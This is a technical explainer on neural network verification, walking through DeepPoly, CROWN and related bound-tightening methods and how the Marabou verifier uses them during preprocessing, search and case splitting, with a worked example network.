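The neuron x6 affects x11 through both x7 and x8, where its coefficients are 1 and −1. The upper line for x10 halves the second coefficient to −0.5. In the third row of the table, DeepPoly has already added 1 and −0.5 to get 0.5. This sum is positive, so DeepPoly uses the upper line of x6 once, with weight 0.5.

Neurify's forward pass replaces x6 separately in x7 and x8, before these two coefficients can meet, and so ends up at 6.

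DeepPoly's lines also differ from Neurify's, so the comparison so far does not show whether the lines or the direction of substitution improved the bound. Running DeepPoly's own lines forwards separates the two effects. The upper expressions are then x1 + 2 for x9 and 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5 for x10. Adding these and the constant 1 gives an upper expression of 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 4.5 for x11, whose maximum is 6. The whole improvement to 5.5 therefore comes from collecting the coefficients first.

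*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) presents BBPoly, a tool that saves time by dividing a network into blocks. For each block, it stores a summary that bounds the neurons at the end directly in terms of those at the start, so back-substitution can jump over the whole block. On the same network, this loosens the bound for x11 by the same half unit, back up to 6, because the summary has already replaced x6 separately in the bounds for x7 and x8.

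Collecting coefficients also helps when comparing outputs. Singh and colleagues' original network has a second output, x12 = x10, and the property to prove is that x11 always exceeds x12. Subtracting the concrete bounds [1, 5.5] and [0, 2] gives a difference between −1 and 5.5, which is too loose to prove the property. DeepPoly instead adds a neuron x13 = x11 − x12 and back-substitutes from it. The two copies of x10 cancel, leaving x9 + 1, which has bounds [1, 4]. The property holds because the lower bound is positive.

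Neurify's expressions can still be tighter than DeepPoly's at some inputs. Neurify's upper expression for x10 is x2 + 1, while DeepPoly's, in terms of the inputs, is 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 1.5. Both have a maximum of 2, but at x1 = x2 = −1 Neurify's expression equals the true value, 0, while DeepPoly's equals 1. A later neuron whose maximum fell near that corner could get a better bound from Neurify.

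### Why the bounds are valid

The proof is by induction over the neurons, in the order DeepPoly processes them. It shows that, for every input in the region, each neuron's value lies within both its symbolic and its concrete bounds. This is true of the input neurons by definition.

Suppose the symbolic and concrete bounds hold for all neurons before x_i. If x_i is a post-activation, its pre-activation lies in [l, u], and the two lines bound the ReLU from above and below on that interval. The concrete bounds λl and u follow from these lines. If x_i is a weighted sum, its symbolic bounds are its exact equation, so only the concrete bounds remain to be proved.

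That argument is a second induction, over the replacement steps. Suppose the current expression c + Σ w_j·x_j is at least x_i for every input in the region. Write L_j and U_j for the symbolic bounds of x_j. If w_j ≥ 0, then w_j·x_j ≤ w_j·U_j. If w_j < 0, multiplying x_j ≥ L_j by w_j reverses the inequality, so w_j·x_j ≤ w_j·L_j. The new expression is therefore at least as large as the old one at every input, so it is also at least x_i. Combining like terms doesn't change its value. Each step eliminates the latest variables in the expression, so the process eventually leaves a number that x_i cannot exceed. The lower bound works the same way with the inequalities reversed.

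The second induction also shows that back-substitution can safely stop early, since every intermediate expression is a valid bound. In the first induction, a ReLU's lines are valid only on [l, u], so one wrong concrete bound can invalidate every bound computed after it. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so floating-point rounding needs separate treatment.

### What back-substitution costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons, moving one neuron's expression back through a layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. Doing this for all n neurons in a layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. Replacing ReLUs only rescales the coefficients, which takes little computation by comparison.

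Layer k needs k − 1 such products to get back to the inputs, so the whole network needs L(L − 1)/2. The total time grows as L²·n³, as Zhong and colleagues derive for DeepPoly. Symbolic interval propagation goes through the network once and needs about L products. Both methods do each product twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds.

The sizes of the matrices matter as well as their number. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, back-substitution through the hidden layers takes about 2.6 million multiplications and a forward pass takes 125,000, excluding constant terms. With 784 inputs, the figures are 22.1 million and 19.6 million. The forward pass carries a coefficient for every input through every layer. Back-substitution reaches the inputs only in its last step, and its extra multiplications come from the network's depth.

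DeepPoly becomes prohibitively slow on very deep networks. Zhong and colleagues report that its CPU version took around 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. BBPoly took less than about an hour per image on similar networks with up to a million neurons. The neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so DeepPoly can process them in parallel.

Singh and colleagues mention that a verifier can save time more simply by back-substituting all the way for only some neurons, or by stopping at a chosen layer and using the concrete bounds there. The second option would have given 6 instead of 5.5 for x11.

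Substituting further back does not always tighten the bound. BBPoly sets λ = 1 on ties, so in the running example its lower expressions for x5 and x6 are x3 and x4. Concretizing x5 + x6 immediately gives x7 ≥ 0, because BBPoly records that a ReLU's output is at least 0. Substituting back to the inputs gives 2·x1, whose minimum is −2. BBPoly avoids this looser bound by concretizing after every step and keeping the best result, which adds little computation to the matrix products.

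### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, describe nearly the same method under the name CROWN. They write it with matrices. Let the row a_k hold the current coefficients of the post-activations in layer k, and let W_k be the weights that lead into that layer. One step of the upper bound is

a_(k−1) = (a_k ⊙ s_k) · W_k,

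where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The row s_k contains the slope of the upper line wherever the coefficient in a_k is positive or zero, and the slope of the lower line wherever it is negative. A separate sum collects the constants. This is the replacement rule from DeepPoly, applied to a whole layer at once.

Like DeepPoly, CROWN chooses the lower line that minimizes the area. The two rules differ only on ties, where CROWN sets the slope to 1 and DeepPoly sets it to 0. Wu and colleagues accordingly list "DeepPoly/CROWN analysis" as a single item among Marabou's bound analyses.

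The two papers use the method for somewhat different purposes. Zhang and colleagues look for the largest distance ε within which no change to a given input x0 can alter the classification, and they allow several ways of measuring distance. The maximum of a linear expression a·x within distance ε of x0 is a·x0 + ε‖a‖_q, where the norm ‖·‖_q depends on the distance chosen. If every input may change by up to ε independently, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the formula agrees with ordinary concretization. A binary search over ε finds the largest value for which the proof succeeds.

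The CROWN experiments show how much it helps to choose the lower slope freely. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, also works backwards but keeps the lower line parallel to the upper one, as Neurify does. On a classifier of handwritten digits with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average proven ε rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN when each pixel could change independently, a 21% increase. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the increase was 26%. Running times roughly doubled because CROWN has to compute separate input coefficients for the lower and upper bounds, which share one set when the lines are parallel.

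Singh and colleagues also found DeepPoly more precise than Fast-Lin on all the benchmarks they compared them on. This supports the area rule as a general policy, but the rule is applied to each ReLU separately and ignores the weights that follow. In the running example, the choice of λ doesn't change the area of the relaxations for x5 and x6, but it does change the back-substituted lower bound of x7, which is −2λ and so ranges from 0 at λ = 0 to −2 at λ = 1.

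### Other activation functions

Back-substitution works for any activation function that can be bounded by a line above and a line below. For the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions, the chord between the two ends of the graph is a valid lower line if the whole input range is positive, and a valid upper line if none of it is. DeepPoly uses the chord in those cases. Otherwise, it draws the lower line through the lower left end of the graph and the upper line through the upper right end, using the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. CROWN uses tangents for these cases and finds the points of contact by binary search, which Zhang and colleagues report adds about 20% to the running time. For a maximum of several neurons, DeepPoly checks whether one neuron's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. If so, the output equals that neuron. If not, the lower expression is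 the neuron with the largest lower bound, and the upper expression is a constant, the largest of the upper bounds. This constant, like those in ReluVal, cuts the connection to the inputs.

### The linear program behind the bounds

A verifier could also use a linear programming solver to find the largest x11 that all the relaxations allow. The constraints would be the network's weighted sums, the input ranges and the triangle around each unfixed ReLU. The solver uses all of these constraints together, while back-substitution uses one line at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPoly, CROWN, Fast-Lin and Neurify as greedy ways of bounding the solution of such a program.

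The link is linear programming duality. If each constraint of a program is multiplied by a suitable number and the results add up to "x11 is at most B", then B is a valid upper bound. Such a set of multipliers is a feasible solution of the dual program, and the dual program asks for the multipliers that make B smallest. Back-substitution produces one set of multipliers. In the running example, they are the coefficients at the moment when DeepPoly replaces each variable:

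- 1 for x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1
- 1.5 for x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1
- 0.5 for x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1
- 1 for x1 ≤ 1
- 0.5 for x2 ≤ 1

After multiplication, the constants on the right are 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. With the constant 1 in x11, they add up to 5.5. All the other variables cancel through the network's equations.

Since the solver finds the best multipliers, its bound is at least as tight as the back-substituted one when both use the same concrete bounds for the ReLUs. In this example the two bounds are equal, because the values x1 = x2 = 1, x5 = 2, x6 = 1, x7 = x9 = 3, x8 = 1 and x10 = 1.5 satisfy every constraint of the program and give x11 = 5.5. In the real network, x6 = 0 at that input, but the triangle around the ReLU also allows x6 = 1.

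*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) proves the connection in general. It shows that the dual program has the form of a backward pass through the network, with one free number between 0 and 1 for each unfixed ReLU, which corresponds to λ. Any choice of these numbers gives a valid bound without a solver. Wong and Kolter set each one to u/(u − l), the slope of the parallel line.

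### Tuning the slopes

Adjusting the slopes of the lower lines gives a verifier an intermediate option between running one backward pass and solving a full linear program. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses such lines in Marabou, with slopes tunable from 0 to 1. Every setting is sound, so an optimizer can try many and stop at any time, though each attempt requires another backward pass. The best slopes generally differ between neurons and between properties.

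If the concrete bounds of the earlier neurons are fixed, the best slopes give a bound equal to the optimum of the linear program, but no tighter. The verifier can get a tighter bound by also tuning the slopes used to bound those earlier neurons, because tighter concrete bounds shrink the triangles. Tuning doesn't improve the upper bound of x11, because all the coefficients are positive during back-substitution, which therefore never uses a lower line.

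Salman and colleagues tested how much solving the linear program exactly would help in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared the results with Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes less computation. The exact solutions only slightly increased the size of change that they could prove safe. A search for counterexamples found them only when the changes were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven size. Part of this gap could come from counterexamples that the search missed. But the linear program also fell well short of exact answers from a complete verifier when they counted how many test images an attacker could cause a network to misclassify.

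Most of the looseness therefore comes from the triangles, and choosing better lines within them removes only a little of it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit with a tighter relaxation for individual neurons, and other methods use constraints that link several neurons. A verifier such as Marabou can also split an unfixed ReLU into its two phases, which removes its triangle.

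## How Marabou computes the bounds before the search

Marabou's input is a set of constraints over numbered variables, which don't have to come from a neural network. DeepPoly and symbolic intervals, however, work on layers, so they need a description of which neurons feed into which. Before its first case split, Marabou therefore simplifies the constraints, reconstructs the layers from them, computes bounds for the neurons and passes those bounds to the solver that runs the search.

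### What a query contains

A user can load a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, or add constraints one at a time through a Python interface. Either way, Marabou stores the constraints in an object named *InputQuery*. Wu and colleagues, describing version 2.0, divide its contents into four kinds: bounds on single variables, other linear constraints, piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLU, and general non-linear constraints such as sigmoid.

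The running example has eleven variables, x1 to x11, with five equations for the weighted sums and four ReLU constraints. The input region and the requirement x11 ≥ 5.2 are both bounds on variables.

### Preprocessing

For each ReLU with input x and output y, Marabou first adds an auxiliary variable a, the equation a = y − x and the bound a ≥ 0. Each phase then corresponds to a bound: a ≤ 0 forces y = x (the active phase), and y ≤ 0 forces y = 0 (the inactive phase).

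A case split can then tighten existing bounds without adding an equation. The simplex solver keeps its equations in a table called the tableau, which it would have to recompute from scratch for each new equation. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding this recomputation more than halved the solver's running time.

Isac writes out a small query in this form with twelve variables: two inputs, three pre-activations, three post-activations, three auxiliary variables and one output. Four equations describe the network and three define the auxiliary variables. The output is f2 + 2·f3, where f2 and f3 are ReLU outputs, and the query requires it to equal −1. Neither term can be negative, so bounds alone show that the query is UNSAT.

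Marabou looks for such contradictions in its next pass, which repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints. It examines one constraint at a time and uses the bounds on some of its variables to tighten the others. Applied forwards from the input, this rule is interval arithmetic. Because an equation can be solved for any of its variables, the same rule also propagates bounds backwards from the output.

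Repeating this propagation enough times proves the running example UNSAT, much as the earlier backward calculation from x11 ≥ 5.2 did. Propagation is not enough if the query instead requires x11 ≥ 4.8. Since x11 can reach 5, this query is SAT and no correct bounds can refute it. Propagation gives x9 ≥ 4.8 − 1 − 2 = 1.8, and hence x7 ≥ 1.8, but then it tightens no further bounds. For x10 it gives only x10 ≥ −0.2, which is weaker than the known lower bound of 0.

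Even so, the bound x7 ≥ 1.8 fixes one ReLU, so Marabou replaces the constraint x9 = ReLU(x7) with the equation x9 = x7. Marabou also merges variables that it finds to be equal and eliminates those that are constant. Here it merges x9 with x7 and eliminates the auxiliary variable x9 − x7, which is always 0. This reduces the query from fifteen variables, including the auxiliary ones, to thirteen. Marabou then renumbers the remaining variables and keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones so that it can report a counterexample with the original numbering.

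Three ReLUs are still unfixed: those after x3, x4 and x8.

### Recovering the layers

The Network-level Reasoner is the part of Marabou that treats the constraints as a network. It stores a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are *Layer* objects. Each one records the layer's weights, the layers that feed it, and the solver variable for each of its neurons. Marabou needs the last of these to pass a bound on a neuron to the right variable.

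Marabou infers this graph from the constraints, using the method constructNetworkLevelReasoner, so users don't have to describe it. In the running example, the equation x3 − x1 − x2 = 0 could define any one of its three variables in terms of the other two. But if x1 and x2 are known to be inputs, only x3 is left to define, so it must be a weighted sum of the inputs. The same goes for x4. Their ReLU constraints then define x5 and x6, which in turn define x7 and x8, and so on up to x11.

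Some sets of constraints lack this structure. For example, if two variables depend on each other, neither can come first. When the inference fails, Marabou does not initialize the Network-level Reasoner, and the search runs without DeepPoly or the other network-level analyses. The search then has looser bounds, but its answers remain correct because it relies on the solver and case splits for completeness.

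Because Marabou recovers the graph from constraints instead of reading it from a network file, it can handle queries that no single file describes. Wu and colleagues report a test of this kind on Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The test checked whether a user could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Graph neural networks are difficult to represent directly in ONNX, so the researchers encoded Decima by hand through the Python interface. Marabou recovered a feed-forward network with residual connections, which carry a layer's values past one or more later layers. It proved that misstating resources would not get a job scheduled earlier for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and it found violations for some.

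Residual connections require the Reasoner to use a graph instead of a list of layers. A neuron can affect a later one through both the layers in between and the residual connection, and back-substitution adds the two contributions before choosing a line, as it did for x6.

Another application checked whether a robot's navigation controller could return the robot to the same state after k steps, making it repeat its movements forever. The query contained k copies of the controller, with constraints that computed each state from the previous state and the chosen action. Marabou inferred a single network from the first state to the last, so its analyses could carry bounds through every step.

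The solver can enforce the final constraint, that the last state equals the first, as an ordinary equation, although this constraint can't be an arrow in an acyclic graph. Joining copies also makes back-substitution require more computation, because the number of matrix products grows with the square of the depth. Ten copies need about 100 times as many products as one.

Users can also constrain hidden neurons. They can require a ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its pre-activation to 0. Marabou can then use that bound in both preprocessing and the network-level analyses.

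### From one symbolic analysis to seven

Marabou has included network-level analysis since its first release in 2019. It kept Reluplex's rules, which derived bounds from one constraint at a time, and added *SymbolicBoundTightener*, which stored the network's layers and bounded each hidden neuron by linear expressions in the inputs. Marabou's developers credited the technique to ReluVal. They found that Marabou on four cores was generally no faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu, and concluded that it needed more network-level reasoning.

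In version 2.0, the Network-level Reasoner takes over this role. It offers seven analyses: interval bound propagation, symbolic bound propagation, DeepPoly/CROWN, tightening by linear programming, forward-backward analysis, tightening by mixed-integer programming, and iterative propagation. The last four require an external linear programming solver.

Symbolic bound propagation carries bounds forward through the network as expressions in the inputs, as described for ReluVal and Neurify. Wu and colleagues cite the Neurify paper for this analysis, but they also cite it for an early version of Marabou that they use as a baseline. The change of citation therefore does not show whether or when Marabou replaced ReluVal's constant bounds with Neurify's sloped ones.

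By default, Marabou bounds each neuron by back-substitution, using the DeepPoly/CROWN analysis. According to Shmuel and Katz, this was still its standard method in 2026, both before and during the search. Their own method also uses symbolic intervals, which give linear bounds on the network's output in terms of its inputs, to tune the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU.

It is less clear whether the default analysis concretizes after every back-substitution step and keeps the best result, as BBPoly does, or concretizes only once it reaches the inputs. Shmuel and Katz describe symbolic tightening as back-substitution and concretization, which fits both. Wu and colleagues refer to the original DeepPoly and CROWN papers without further details.

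Both options are sound, and with DeepPoly's lines they give the same bounds in the running example. The bounds can differ when the lower line of a ReLU is y ≥ x, as with BBPoly's two lower bounds for x7. In Marabou, the difference would matter little for that neuron, because interval propagation already gives x7 ≥ 0 and the solver can keep that bound.

Most users will run Marabou's defaults, which its README lists as a single thread, DeepPoly for the bounds, and DeepSoI during the search. Marabou solves the linear programs with its own simplex engine unless the user builds it with Gurobi, which the README recommends for speed. Marabou's Python documentation lists settings for parallel solving, time limits and the choice of ReLU to split, but none for the bound analysis. Isac calls that documentation outdated, so the lack of a listed setting is weak evidence that current versions don't have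 one.

Marabou can also skip its own search. In this mode, after preprocessing and the bound analyses, it encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program and gives it to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues included this option because Gurobi and Marabou's solver can be strong on different problems.

### Exchanging bounds with the solver

Before an analysis, Marabou gives the layers the solver's most recent bounds. These can be tighter than the bounds implied by the network alone, because the solver also uses the output requirement. In the modified example, x7 ≥ 1.8 holds for every input that could make x11 reach 4.8, and those are the only inputs the search needs to consider. It does not hold for the whole input region, since x7 is 0 at x1 = x2 = 0.

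DeepPoly then computes its own bounds. Most of them match what the solver already has, but two upper bounds are better.

| Neuron | Solver's bounds | DeepPoly's bounds | Bounds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [1.8, 4] | [0, 3] | [1.8, 3] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x11 | [4.8, 7] | [1, 5.5] | [4.8, 5.5] |

The solver's lower bounds are tighter because they come from the output requirement, which DeepPoly does not use as it works back to the inputs. DeepPoly gets tighter upper bounds by cancelling x2 between x5 and x6, which propagation through single constraints can't do. Both sets of bounds hold for every counterexample, so Marabou can combine them.

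Marabou returns the tighter bounds to the search procedure immediately. The simplex solver uses them as limits on its variables, and Marabou also uses them to check whether each ReLU constraint has only one possible phase left.

The constraint-level rules can also derive more bounds from the new ones. Since x9 equals x7, x9 is now at most 3, so x11 ≥ 4.8 requires x10 ≥ 4.8 − 1 − 3 = 0.8. The ReLU after x8 therefore has a positive output and must be active, which gives x8 ≥ 0.8. Because x8 = x5 − x6 and x6 is never negative, x5 is also at least 0.8, so the ReLU after x3 must be active too.

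Together, the two kinds of reasoning have fixed two more ReLUs. DeepPoly's bounds alone would have fixed neither, since they still allow x3 and x8 to be negative. Neurify's symbolic bounds would have worked equally well here, because they also give x7 ≤ 3.

Only the ReLU after x4 remains unfixed. Because x1 + x2 = x5 ≥ 0.8, neither input is below −0.2, so the range of x4 = x1 − x2 shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1.2, 1.2].

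If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the query is UNSAT and no search is necessary. Shmuel and Katz give the example of checking whether a small network's output can be negative. DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], which is slightly too loose to rule this out. Their method adds constraints that involve two ReLUs at once and narrows the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves the query UNSAT. It is too slow to repeat throughout the search, so they use it only for the initial bounds and use DeepPoly for later runs.

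### What DeepSoI gains from tighter bounds

When the bounds don't settle the query, Marabou starts DeepSoI, which tries to reduce the sum of the ReLU errors, each min(y − x, y), to zero.

A convex solver can't minimize that sum directly, because taking a minimum makes it non-convex. In the sum-of-infeasibilities paper, Wu and colleagues therefore choose one phase for each ReLU. The error is then y − x if the ReLU is treated as active and y if inactive. Both are linear, so the solver can minimize the total for that combination of phases, called a phase pattern.

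DeepSoI uses a randomized method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, to move between patterns. It proposes a new pattern, uses the convex solver to find that pattern's lowest total error, and accepts the pattern with a certain probability. This helps it escape patterns that are better than all their neighbours but still have errors. DeepSoI stops as soon as it finds a pattern whose total error is zero.

Tighter bounds help DeepSoI in several ways. If they make the relaxation infeasible, the convex solver returns UNSAT and DeepSoI doesn't need to look at any patterns. If they fix a ReLU, its relaxation becomes exact, so its error is always zero and DeepSoI has one fewer phase to choose. They also shrink the triangles of the ReLUs that remain unfixed.

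The example shows all but the first of these benefits. The three unfixed ReLUs have eight possible phase patterns, four of which treat the ReLU after x8 as inactive. None of those four can reach zero error, because the relaxation requires x10 ≥ 0.8, and x10 is the error of that ReLU when it is treated as inactive. A search that started at one of these patterns would have to switch that ReLU to active before it could succeed.

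With the exchanged bounds, only two patterns remain, one for each phase of the ReLU after x4. The area of that ReLU's triangle relaxation falls from 2 to 0.72. The sum of infeasibilities can reach zero under both patterns, for instance at x1 = x2 = 1, where x4 and x6 are both 0 and x11 is 5. DeepSoI therefore finds a counterexample whichever pattern it tries first, and Marabou returns SAT without a case split.

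On larger networks, DeepSoI often uses up its budget without reducing the total error to zero. This doesn't prove the query UNSAT, since an untried phase pattern might still work. Marabou then has to split on a ReLU, creating one branch for each phase. It picks the ReLU with the largest effect on the total error, as estimated from DeepSoI's earlier phase changes. In each branch, the auxiliary variables turn the chosen phase into new bounds, which the Network-level Reasoner can use in its next analysis.

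## Recomputing the bounds after a case split

A case split restricts one ReLU to a single phase in each branch. The bounds from before the split stay valid in both branches because each branch contains a subset of the inputs the verifier was already considering. But these bounds are often looser than necessary, so Marabou reruns its bound analysis in each branch.

### What a split changes

Suppose Marabou splits on the ReLU between x3 and x5 in the running example. Before the split, the relaxation let x5 lie anywhere in a triangle below the line 0.5·x3 + 1. After the split, x5 is exactly 0 in the branch x3 ≤ 0 and exactly x3 in the branch x3 ≥ 0, so this ReLU no longer adds any error.

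The split also tightens the bounds in later layers. In the branch x3 ≤ 0, x5 is 0, so x7 = x5 + x6 becomes x6, and x8 = x5 − x6 becomes −x6. Since x6 is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative. So x8 is never positive, and the ReLU after it must also be inactive, which means that one split has fixed two ReLUs. The same effect explains why Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network before the bounds fixed the rest.

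DeepPoly does not tighten the bounds of neurons in the same layer or earlier ones, because its calculations for x3 and x4 do not use x5. Marabou's constraint-level rules also work backwards and can tighten those bounds, as they did when x5 ≥ 0.8 narrowed the range of x4. The weaker condition x3 ≥ 0 does not help them here, because either input can still be −1 as long as the other is 1.

### Marabou's cycle

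According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou runs its network-level analysis whenever the search reaches a new state, and always with the latest bounds. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Marabou chooses an unfixed ReLU and imposes one of its phases by tightening the bounds of existing variables.
2. The Network-level Reasoner takes the current bounds into its layer graph and runs DeepPoly.
3. Marabou gives every tighter bound straight back to the search procedure. Constraint-level rules may derive more bounds from these and fix further ReLUs.
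4. If some lower bound now exceeds the matching upper bound, Marabou closes the branch. Otherwise, DeepSoI looks for an assignment that satisfies every ReLU. If it finds one, the answer is SAT. If the convex relaxation has no solution, Marabou closes the branch.
5. If the branch is still open, Marabou splits on another ReLU. After closing a branch, it goes back to the most recent split with an untried phase. If there is none, the answer is UNSAT.

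Wu and colleagues describe the search as a lazy form of DPLL(T), the usual architecture of SMT solvers. In this architecture, one part of the solver chooses between cases, and a theory solver checks whether the chosen cases are consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT, another verifier, follows this architecture more literally. It represents the phase of each ReLU by a Boolean variable and lets a SAT solver assign the values. Its theory solver then uses abstraction to bound the network under those phases. If the bounds rule out a violation, the theory solver reports a conflict. If they fix more ReLUs, it returns those phases to the SAT solver as consequences. Marabou passes the same information as bounds on numeric variables.

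### Restoring the bounds

Backtracking has to undo every bound that depended on the abandoned split. In the branch x3 ≤ 0, x11 is at most 3, but with x3 ≥ 0 it can reach 5. If Marabou kept the bound of 3 in the second branch, it would return UNSAT for the query x11 ≥ 4.8, which has a solution.

Marabou 2.0 stores variable bounds and ReLU phases in context-dependent data structures. Each has a context level, a notion Marabou's developers borrowed from the SMT solver CVC4. The level increases at a split and decreases on backtracking, and the structures save and restore their contents automatically.

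In the example, the upper bound of x11 is 5.5 at level 0, before any split. Marabou enters the branch x3 ≤ 0 at level 1 and lowers the bound to 3. When it returns to level 0, it restores the bound to 5.5 and changes the ReLU after x8 from inactive back to unfixed. It then starts the branch x3 ≥ 0 from those values.

Earlier versions of Marabou saved the whole simplex tableau at each split to restore it later. Version 2.0 doesn't need to, because its splits change only bounds, and Wu and colleagues report that this drastically reduced memory use. When Marabou produces proofs, it must also return the data structures behind the proof to the earlier bounds whenever the search undoes a split, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes.

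Restoring the bounds also discards whatever Marabou derived in the closed branch. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* identifies this as a general weakness of branch-and-bound verifiers and proposes turning closed branches into extra constraints for the rest of the search.

### The search tree for x11 ≥ 5.2

Marabou's preprocessing can refute this query without any splits by propagating bounds backwards from the output. The following tree uses only DeepPoly and interval arithmetic, to show what the forward bounds contribute. It uses the requirement x11 ≥ 5.2 only to decide whether a branch can be closed.

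| Search state | x7 | x8 | Upper bound of x11 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] | 5.5 | split on x3 |
| x3 ≤ 0 | [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | 3 | close |
| x3 ≥ 0 | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] | 5.5 | split on x4 |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 5 | close |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | 5 | close |

With x3 ≤ 0, the ReLU after x8 is inactive, so x10 = 0 and x11 = x7 + 1 = x6 + 1. DeepPoly's upper line for x6 gives

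x6 + 1 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 2 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 2 ≤ 3.

With x3 ≥ 0, x5 equals x3, and back-substitution gives

x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 ≤ 1.5·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 2.5 = 1.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 + 2.5 ≤ 5.5.

The split has not improved the bound. At the root, the upper expression for x11 was largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where x3 = 2. The old upper line for x5 meets the ReLU at that point, so making x5 exact removes no error there. The remaining error comes from x6, which is 0 at this input although its upper line is 1 there.

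Splitting on x4 removes this error. With x4 ≤ 0, x6 is 0 and both x7 and x8 equal x3, so x11 = 2·x3 + 1 ≤ 5. With x4 ≥ 0, x7 = x3 + x4 = 2·x1 and x8 = x3 − x4 = 2·x2. The ReLU after x8 is still unfixed, but its upper line gives x11 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 + 2 ≤ 5, which is enough to close this leaf. All three leaves are closed, so the query is UNSAT.

A different first split would have produced a smaller tree. If Marabou split on x8 at the root, the inactive branch would have x10 = 0 and x11 = x7 + 1 ≤ 4. In the active branch, x10 = x8, so

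x11 = (x5 + x6) + (x5 − x6) + 1 = 2·x5 + 1 ≤ x3 + 3 ≤ 5.

The troublesome x6 cancels, and two leaves settle the query.

Splitting in an early layer isn't always best, but there are good reasons to do it. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) applies Marabou to networks with sign functions in place of ReLUs and recommends splitting in early layers because this helps symbolic bound tightening in all later layers. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* estimates this indirect benefit by accounting for how a split would change the relaxations of later neurons. Marabou's default rule instead measures the effect of a ReLU's phase on DeepSoI's total error.

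### The constraint that back-substitution leaves out

In the table, x7 and x8 have the same bounds at x3 ≥ 0 as at the root. DeepPoly would have produced looser bounds if it had substituted all the way to the inputs.

At the root, the lower line for x5 was y ≥ 0. After the split, DeepPoly uses the exact equation x5 = x3 instead. The lower line for x6 is still 0, so the lower bound of x7 becomes

x5 + x6 ≥ x3 + 0 = x1 + x2 ≥ −2.

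For x8, the upper line of x6 goes in with a negative sign:

x5 − x6 ≥ x3 − (0.5·x4 + 1) = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 ≥ −3.

Both minima occur at x1 = x2 = −1, where x3 = −2. The split excludes this input, but after DeepPoly replaces x3 with x1 + x2, it bounds the expression using only the ranges of x1 and x2, which still include −1. The calculation therefore uses the equation x5 = x3 without the condition x3 ≥ 0.

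The looser bounds then affect the next layer. With x7 in [−2, 3], the ReLU after x7 is no longer fixed and needs an upper line, 0.6·x7 + 1.2. With x8 in [−3, 2], the upper line for x10 becomes 0.4·x8 + 1.2. Back-substitution from x11 now gives

x11 ≤ 0.6·x7 + 0.4·x8 + 3.4 ≤ 1.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 + 3.6 ≤ 5.6.

A branch with fewer possible inputs has ended up with a looser bound than its parent.

| Bound | Root | x3 ≥ 0, substituted to the inputs | x3 ≥ 0, after intersection |
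|---|---|---|---|
| x7, lower | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| x8, lower | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| x11, upper | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

After a case split, the verifier can intersect the new bounds with the inherited ones, keeping the tighter lower and upper bounds. If the two ranges don't overlap, the branch contains no inputs and the verifier can close it.

Interval arithmetic would also restore the two lower bounds here. Since x5 and x6 are both at least 0 and x6 is at most 2, x7 is at least 0 and x8 is at least −2. Concretizing one step earlier would restore the same bounds. At that stage x3 is still a variable, so the bound from the split applies to it, and the intermediate expressions x3 and x3 − 0.5·x4 − 1 have minima of 0 and −2 when x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 2. A verifier that concretizes after every replacement, like BBPoly, therefore partly accounts for split constraints without any special treatment.

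A verifier should intersect the concrete bounds of x7 and x8 before it draws the lines for x9 and x10, because those lines depend on the bounds. If it waited until the end of the pass, it would have computed every later layer with the larger triangles.

Inheriting bounds also makes it worthwhile to spend more time tightening them at the root, as Shmuel and Katz do with their multi-neuron analysis. Every later search state keeps the tighter bounds, even though DeepPoly could not rederive them.

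### β-CROWN's multipliers

Intersection can only preserve bounds that the verifier has already found or can find by other means. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the split constraints in back-substitution, which can produce bounds that no earlier state had.

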